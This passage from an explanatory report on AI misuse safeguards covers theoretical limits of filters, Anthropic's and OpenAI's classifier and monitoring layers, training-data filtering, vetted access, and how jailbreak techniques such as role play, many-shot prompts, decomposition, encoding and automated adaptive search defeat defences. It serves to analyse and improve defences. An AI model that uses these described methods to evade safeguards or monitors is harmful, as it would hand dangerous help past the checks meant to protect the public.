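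Timing is also a problem. A monitor that raises the alarm at the first piece will flag many innocent people, but one that waits for the last piece may be too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore gives credit only for alarms within a certain window. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the trade-off gets much worse when attackers can retry and use accounts that the service can't link, unless the service adds a safeguard such as reliable identity checks, a cost for new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

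### Behaviours that training makes rare

If developers could train a model so well that it never misbehaved, it would need no filter against jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the usual kind of training can't achieve this. They describe a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

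P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P gives the probability of each text the model might write, P₋ and P₊ give the same for the bad and good writers, and α is the weight of the bad one. Safety training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues assume that α is still above zero, that the bad writer behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that the two writers' styles are different enough. They measure this difference by β, the least amount of evidence that a typical sentence by the bad writer gives about who wrote it.

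Under these assumptions, they prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad writer, where ε is the largest remaining gap on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1. The idea of the proof is that a model continues a text in the manner of what came before. Each sentence in the bad writer's style is further evidence that the bad writer is at work, and it multiplies the odds in that writer's favour by roughly e^β. However low the odds are at the start, enough multiplications will make them high.

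Developers gain little by reducing the bad writer's weight, because the length of the attacker's prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments with the Llama family of open models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 4.3 sentences when log(1/α) is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. So if the weight is about 160,000 times smaller, the attacker needs only two or three more sentences. Having the model write n answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only log n inside the bracket.

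These estimates are rough. Nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so the researchers trained stand-ins, and they tested traits such as agreeableness rather than help with weapons. Their method made Llama 2 13B misbehave after a few sentences. But the theorem applies only if a model contains something like a writer who stays bad whatever the prompt, and it is debatable whether modern models do.

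Wolf and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, it takes a longer prompt to elicit bad behaviour from a model that is better trained or has protective standing instructions. A strict limit on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory, though it would also stop people from giving the model long documents to read. The theorem is about a model with no filter around it. The prompt in the proof consists of sentences typical of the bad behaviour, which a filter would be built to detect.

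### Rules that no program can apply exactly

Some rules are impossible for any filter to enforce perfectly. Chat models write programs, and a developer may want to block every program that would do harm when run. Glukhov and colleagues point out that no filter can judge every program correctly. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result showing that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can always tell which do.

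The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a program does nothing harmful, and we add a harmful action at the end. The new program does harm only if the original part finishes. A perfect filter for harmful programs would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

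*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies which rules a filter can enforce exactly, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. This is because the filter and the algorithm perform the same task. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

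A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, like the earlier rule against the word "purple". A rule against programs that ever perform a certain harmful action is undecidable, and so is a rule against messages that would lead a reader to do harm, assuming the reader carries out every instruction perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. No human reader meets those conditions, and Amer and colleagues say they haven't proved a theorem about persuasion.

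This matters less in practice than it may seem. Real models produce answers of limited length, so the number of possible answers is finite, and an exact filter could in principle be a list of the forbidden ones. The list would be far too long to write, and no general method exists for working out what belongs on it, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter. Developers can also require every program to finish within a known number of steps, so that a filter can run it safely and see what it does.

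A filter can also misjudge infinitely many texts and still be wrong very rarely in use, because most of those texts may never come up. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers less often than that rate. They show only that such a filter exists, and for an undecidable rule there is no general method for building one.

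Low average error is less reassuring when attackers choose the requests. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden answer half the time, and each such answer does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is then at least

1/1,000,000 × 1/2 × $10,000,000 = $5

per request, however well the filter does on ordinary requests. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate together with the kind of use and the kind of attacker it assumes.

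Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which also covers answers of limited length. An encoded harmful text is still harmful to a reader who has the key, and some code could turn any harmful text into any harmless one. A filter therefore can't guarantee that an answer it lets through is safe, because blocking everything that some reader might be able to decode into something harmful would mean blocking every answer.

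The argument is valid, but it holds filters to an unreasonable standard. By the same standard, a post office could never deliver a postcard, since "lovely weather here" might be a signal to start a robbery. A practical filter only has to judge how likely an answer is to be in code. It can also check the prompt, where a user would normally have to explain the code to the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this result doesn't apply to filters that consider prompts and answers together.

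### Filters weaker than the model

Even if a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. A filter has to check a huge number of requests without delaying them much, so developers usually make it smaller and faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that attackers can sometimes exploit this difference.

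Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is a way to lock a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a certain amount of computation. One version is based on the number

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. To find it, one starts with r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that using more computers at once doesn't help.

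An attacker could choose t so that the model has time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't. The filter might still block anything that looks like a puzzle, so Ball and colleagues show how to make the locked message look like the random choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt. A filter without the time to open the puzzle can't tell the resulting prompts from innocent ones.

One paper concludes that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of disguised harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent source. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers think. It covers only filters that let innocent prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would stop the attack.

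This theorem establishes only that "there exist a model" with a hole that filters can't close, and Ball and colleagues built one for their proof. Their model searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and obeys the message inside. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, and no sensible developer would train a model to do it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that every model has such a hole.

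*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, answers that one such model is enough, because a filter designed without access to a model's internals has to work whatever those internals are. This is a good answer if the filter belongs to a regulator who can't inspect the model, but a weaker one if it belongs to the developer, who only has to protect one model and can test what that model does with strange prompts.

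But the theorem is relevant in practice. Real models can follow some instructions that weaker filters can't read, as the previous section described, and in small experiments Ball and colleagues found that published filters usually missed more harmful prompts when the prompts were encoded. Encoding a prompt is much cruder than using a time-lock puzzle, and a classifier that reads the model's replies can often stop it.

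Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that checks replies can fail, even if it is more powerful than the model, when the harm in a reply becomes apparent only after more computation than the filter can do. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers. Someone might have to carry out the plan to discover the harm. This result too concerns a specially constructed case. They note that a filter for replies is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Many of the answers that developers most want to block, such as clear instructions for making a known poison, are closer to this easy case than to the business plan.

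Ball and colleagues conclude that good filtering needs about as much computing power as the model itself, as well as access to the model's internals. This goes a little further than their theorems do. The theorems show that filters with less computing power than the model fail for some models, but not that they fail for the models people actually use, or that a filter with more computing power would succeed. Developers would also have to make sure that a filter as capable as the model was itself safe. The conclusion is still reasonable as practical advice for developers, who can inspect the internals of their own models.

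### The comparison with software

Programmers have worked under similar limits for decades. Rice's theorem applies to all software, so no tool can find every flaw in every program. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. People still bank online and use antivirus programs because these systems can be safe enough without being perfect.

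Anthropic makes the same comparison in defence of its own safeguards, noting that no software is immune to vulnerabilities. It aims to make jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce" and to find the serious ones before criminals do. The theorems don't rule this out. A theorem may guarantee that a successful prompt exists, but an attacker can learn little from it about how long the prompt will take to find or whether the developer will notice the search. If finding it takes thousands of blocked attempts from an account that the developer is watching, most criminals will probably try something else. Glukhov and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

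However, the comparison with software makes jailbreaks look easier to fix than they are in some ways. Anthropic says that people generally find and patch software flaws more easily than jailbreaks. A programmer can often trace a flaw to a few lines of code and rewrite them. A model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters working together, so there is usually no faulty line to correct, and retraining the model to refuse one request may change how it responds to others.

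Engineers can prove some software correct rather than just "safe enough". Amer and colleagues mention an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, that has a mathematical proof of correctness. Rice's theorem allows this because it rules out a method that works for every program, not a proof about a particular one. But such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for "don't help attackers". The same sentence would have to count as acceptable from the administrator and harmful from the extortionist.

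Software can also keep commands separate from data. A well-designed database treats whatever a customer types into a form as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model receives everything as text, with no firm boundary between the two. Even a firm boundary wouldn't stop jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

The comparison works best when a model takes actions as well as writing text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, a company can prevent an AI agent from sending money to unapproved accounts, even if someone has persuaded the agent to try, and the monitor doesn't have to understand the conversation. But this doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making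 a nerve agent. The monitor then has to judge the text, which involves all the difficulties of filtering.

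## How well do the strongest safeguards hold up?

A filter that can't be perfect might still stop nearly every attack that people try. Anthropic has published the fullest record of such a filter under attack in its work on Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses more kinds of safeguard but has published less about how each one performs. Both companies' safeguards stop most attackers, but experts have found universal jailbreaks for versions of both.

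### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid buying and purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found that including permitted topics was essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

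Next, a version of Claude without refusal training writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. It also uses a model to generate new attacks, and adds ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers learn what not to flag. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

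Anthropic then trains the two classifiers described earlier, one for prompts and one for answers. It also trains the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a secret code with the model, because the answer classifier receives only the answer and might not be able to decode it.

One high score from the answer classifier cuts an answer off for good, so in use only the highest score so far matters. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, however, so Sharma and colleagues train on a blend:

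p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

Training starts with ω at 0, so the classifier learns from every fragment, and ω rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of the run.

### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to all ten of their questions about weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports covered all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six, even with all their reports combined.

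The researchers then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different setups:

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Nearly all the protection against these prompts came from the classifiers rather than from trained refusals. The first figure is low probably because attackers had reworded their questions so much that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave a harmful answer.

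Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the safeguards. Some attackers asked a milder version of the question, and others drew out very long answers that gained points through length. Researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an engineering mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier triggered.

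To estimate the odds for a novice who needs ten correct answers, Sharma and colleagues treat the best attacker's six out of ten as a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because some questions were much easier than others. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

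The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Its resistance to attack is less impressive than it looks, because it had gone a fair way towards being the model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics, this time for chemical weapons only. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to produce answers. But no people adapted their methods to attack the new version. The 2025 paper shows only the first version withstanding determined people, and that version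 was unusable.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by safeguards online. Participants beat the challenge within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the question

In later testing, Anthropic found two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful question into pieces and scatter them through a long, harmless text, so that the prompt classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the answer classifier wasn't given.

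Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent and 49 percent, respectively. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues measured small losses in newer models, which suggests that this prediction was right.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the pair. The main change is an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer alongside the question that prompted it. This makes disguises harder to create, but the classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair.

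To reduce the compute needed, the researchers first put a smaller classifier in front of the better one. It passes anything suspicious to the better classifier and doesn't block anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. Only about a tenth of traffic needed the better classifier.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. Research on refusal directions showed that a model's internal activity, which it computes anyway while writing, contains signals about harm. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers representing that activity and turns it into a score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. During training they average the probe's scores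 over 16 fragments so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

In the final system the probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

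| Design | Computing cost, old pair = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final design. They found one serious vulnerability but no technique that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

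The saving in computing is huge and hard to dispute, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues present the refusal rate as falling from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the first figure comes from the 2025 paper, which used different rules and traffic. In the table, the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073 percent, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

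The evidence that the final design is harder to break rests on a single vulnerability. If it were as weak as the old pair, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which probably makes that 12 percent too low, since one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The final design is probably stronger, but how much stronger is unknown.

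According to a footnote in the paper, no participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the final test may likewise partly reflect who was looking for one.

### The layers around OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for Sol, Terra and Luna, a family of models released in July. A harmful request first has to get past the model's trained refusals. If the model starts to answer, several systems may interrupt it.

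OpenAI runs activation classifiers on Sol and Terra for higher-risk uses. These monitor the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probe does. When the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either resumes the answer or ends it.

All conversations also pass through a two-stage scan. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second, reasoning model places the answer in OpenAI's written classification of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

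The last layer checks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. If an account looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may subject it to automated or human review, tighten its restrictions or ban it. This partly counters the decomposition attacks in the previous section, in which each request looks innocent, but only if OpenAI can tell that the requests come from the same person.

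OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in this system. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent for the same model without a jailbreak. The trained refusals stopped almost nothing, and the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 10 percent, and then to zero after OpenAI had worked on that particular attack.

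The UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and writing attacks. Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the monitoring model's reasoning and see at once which messages the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak it received, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for the same model, so a fixed search's failure to find one is weak evidence that experts would fail too.

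For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked mainly on the model's own refusals. According to its system card, refusals of a fixed set of jailbreaks, with the outer safeguards off, rose even more in biology than in the cybersecurity tests described earlier:

| Type of request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |

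According to the biology figures, Sol's refusals were almost useless against these attacks, so its protection depended almost entirely on the systems around it. Astra has substantial protection from both its refusals and the systems around it.

OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations access to Astra's safeguards and told them what each stage had blocked. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to provide a real gain in forbidden help, and OpenAI also considered how much of its ability the model kept. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks on software, and the company added mitigations for them.

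SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted biology requests into harmful and harmless and tested the fully guarded model on them. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful ones, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about what a model should refuse, which might explain some of the roughly one in six harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse. SecureBio has also noted that the risk from answering such requests varies a lot.

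### How much another layer adds

In the earlier example, three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks together let through only 0.1 percent, assuming they fail independently. If the same attacks beat all three, 10 percent get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes.

Suppose that a share s of attacks beats every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10 percent overall, the share that gets through is

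s + (1 − s) × q³, where q = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s)

With s at 1 percent, about 1.07 percent of attacks get through, more than ten times as many as with full independence. With s at 5 percent, about 5.01 percent get through. In both cases the shared weakness accounts for nearly all the failures, so adding a fourth or fifth layer of the same kind would hardly help.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough check. On a set of deliberately hard cases, OpenAI reports how often its monitors catch high-risk activity from the prompt, from the answer and overall:

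| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed overall | Expected if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

The last column multiplies the first two. The comparison assumes the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check catches it, which seems the natural reading. In both subjects, the monitors miss about four times as many cases as independent checks would. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer hardly helps. The same monitoring system does both checks, so a case that gets past one is likely to get past the other.

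Attackers make matters worse by looking for the shared weaknesses, as in the tests mentioned earlier that defeated several layers together.

Developers can reduce the overlap by making the layers different from one another. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found, on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though a probe takes almost no extra compute. So a developer may gain more from adding a new kind of layer that uses little compute than from adding a compute-heavy layer of a kind it already has.

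Layered safeguards can also protect against a developer's own mistakes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's current flagship rarely refused a set of biology requests about evading screening when its outer classifiers were switched off. Earlier models had usually refused them. Every version with the full safeguards blocked all of the requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

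Here the second layer worked as intended, but a test of the complete system would have missed the fault, and the model would have gone on sale with one fewer defence than its developer believed. Testers therefore need to switch off the layers one by one, which requires the developer's cooperation.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All these safeguards have to recognise a harmful request or answer. A developer could avoid some of that work by never training the model on the dangerous facts, because a jailbreak can only bring out what the model has learned.

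In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on about 550 billion word fragments. They had another model list technical terms from papers on dangerous biology. A small classifier then decided whether to remove each training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two and never went to the classifier, so the whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In their strictest version, they did not use the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training documents.

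The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched unfiltered models on tests of unrelated abilities.

The more important result concerns open-weight models, whose users can easily remove trained refusals. Earlier defenses against such tampering failed after a few hundred steps of further training, and often sooner. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million word fragments of text about biological threats, which the researchers describe as a more than tenfold improvement. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which is much harder than getting it to answer questions it was trained to refuse.

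It isn't impossible, though. Three hundred million fragments is less than a thousandth of the model's original training data, so a well-funded group with more text could presumably go further, although a group with that much specialist text may have less need for the model.

A more awkward weakness of filtering is that models can still use the missing information when it is in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out of its training data. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

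These were also small models, trained only until the unfiltered one got half of the biology questions right. A leading model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains. Filtering also suits some dangers much better than others. A developer can probably remove papers on enhancing viruses and lose few customers, but the knowledge needed for a cyberattack is mostly ordinary programming knowledge, and no company will sell a model that can't program.

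### Reserving abilities for vetted users

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including the vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. The alternative is to keep the ability in the model and decide who may use it. This addresses the case where a network administrator and an extortionist type the same sentence, because the developer considers the person as well as the request.

OpenAI runs one such programme for biology and one for cybersecurity. Organisations can apply on behalf of their staff, and individual security workers can verify their identity and request access. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests. For its most capable cybersecurity work, OpenAI first opened Astra to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

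The tier makes an enormous difference to what the model will do. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed different kinds of security work:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing a test attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test break-ins | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Approved users could also complete every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, including some outside the tier's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even for approved users. So OpenAI can set quite different limits for different people, which no classifier could do from the text alone. It gives strangers almost no help with writing attacks, but gives professionals most of what they need if their applications are approved.

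These figures show that the tier is useful to defenders, but they don't measure how well it keeps criminals out. OpenAI itself lists stolen accounts and approved users who misuse their access, both raised earlier, among the threats. The stronger account security it requires from individual members helps only with stolen accounts.

Jailbreaks can also bypass vetting, because everyone uses the same underlying model and only the refusals and classifiers described in this section keep people without approval from using the reserved abilities. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserved large-scale searches for software flaws and the writing of complex attacks for approved users, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks unlocked similar long tasks. Vetting does let a developer make the standard settings much stricter while still serving its professional customers. But to keep a reserved ability from a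 skilled attacker, the developer would have to give the public a different model that lacks it.

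## What happens to a fix once attackers adapt to it?

Developers fix most of the serious jailbreaks they learn about, and attackers then look for ones that the fixes don't cover. This has gone on since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer can easily check that a fix stops the old attack, but that is weak evidence that the fix will still work after attackers study it and change their methods.

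### Five kinds of attack and their fixes

The first popular jailbreaks used role play. Users asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, or presented a harmful request as part of a story. Developers trained their models to refuse such prompts, and this worked on prompts similar to those used in training. As an earlier section described, every role-play attack on Claude v1.3 failed in 2023. But a request can be presented as fiction in endless ways, and a model can't refuse them all without also refusing novelists. Role play still worked in 2025, when an automated attacker settled on a fictional setting to get past a defence built to stop jailbreaks.

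In July 2023, researchers showed that a computer could find strings of characters that made open models comply with harmful requests, and that some of these strings also worked on commercial models. Most of the strings looked like gibberish, so a filter that blocked very improbable text could catch them. Attackers responded by searching for readable text instead. This may even have helped them, because searching for gibberish is slow. One standard method makes about 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 word fragments.

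Very long prompts became a problem as developers let models read whole books at once. An attacker could fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model would tend to continue the pattern. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that extra refusal training only forced the attacker to write a longer prompt. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked much better. Attackers later hid a harmful question by scattering pieces of it through a long prompt, which is partly why Anthropic built its exchange classifier.

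In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an innocent question and moves towards a harmful one in small steps, so that no single message looks alarming. The natural fix is to judge the whole conversation, but a monitor that does this can still lose track of an attacker who starts a new conversation or opens a new account. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its old jailbreak test with one in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate over several turns, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well on the new test as its recent predecessors.

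The newest type is automated search, in which a program, usually another language model, writes prompts, tests them on the target and improves them based on the responses. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated search is hard to train against because its prompts have no fixed style and might use role play, escalation or something nobody has thought of.

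OpenAI responds by running such searches itself. It built GPT-Red, an automated attacker that improves by practising against other models, and it trains its own models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. This has helped a lot, but as the previous section noted, OpenAI's searches still found new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra.

### Why published defences look better than they are

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

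The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used several general attack methods, all of which repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and revise the best attempts. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it.

| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Protective instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
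| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on sample attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Defences often became much less effective once attackers adapted to them. MetaSecAlign had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. MELON did somewhat better against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

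Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection. The two problems have a lot in common, since both involve someone searching for text that gets past a safeguard, but two broken defences are a rather small sample for jailbreaks in particular.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 of its prompt injection challenges. On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100 percent of the time. So a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against human attackers.

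The original results were misleading mainly because the tests were weak. Many tests used a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or a general-purpose attack program that hadn't been adapted to the new defence. If a defence has learned from a similar list, the test mostly measures memorisation. In other areas of machine learning, a system that has memorised its examples may still do well on ordinary new cases. That helps less in security, because attackers deliberately look for cases that don't resemble the examples.

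Researchers who invent a defence may have little reason to spend months breaking it, yet they often know its weaknesses best. Nasr and colleagues recommend that they try to break it by hand and make it easy for others to try. A failed attempt only shows that the people who tried couldn't break the defence with the methods they used.

Automatic scoring can also be misleading. One automated attacker learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such tricks.

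These results don't imply that attackers can beat commercial safeguards 90 percent of the time. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, a description of how the defence worked or access to the detector's confidence scores. They were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. They argue that a defence can't credibly be called secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is right for encryption but too strict for a service that can notice an attack and close the account. The researchers also accept that detectors help block unsophisticated attackers.

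The same concern about fixed tests applies to the figures for Astra. OpenAI made its fixed set of prompts by instructing attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore likely to do badly, and some of the large gap between the two models reflects how OpenAI built the test.

But OpenAI guarded against mere memorisation by taking half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers quite unlike those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. That result is much better evidence of real progress than a high score on familiar attacks, though OpenAI chose both the defence and the attackers.

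### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards in partnership with leading developers for long enough to compare several generations. As earlier sections noted, it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so it records how much work each one took:

| System | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | more than 7 hours |
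| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
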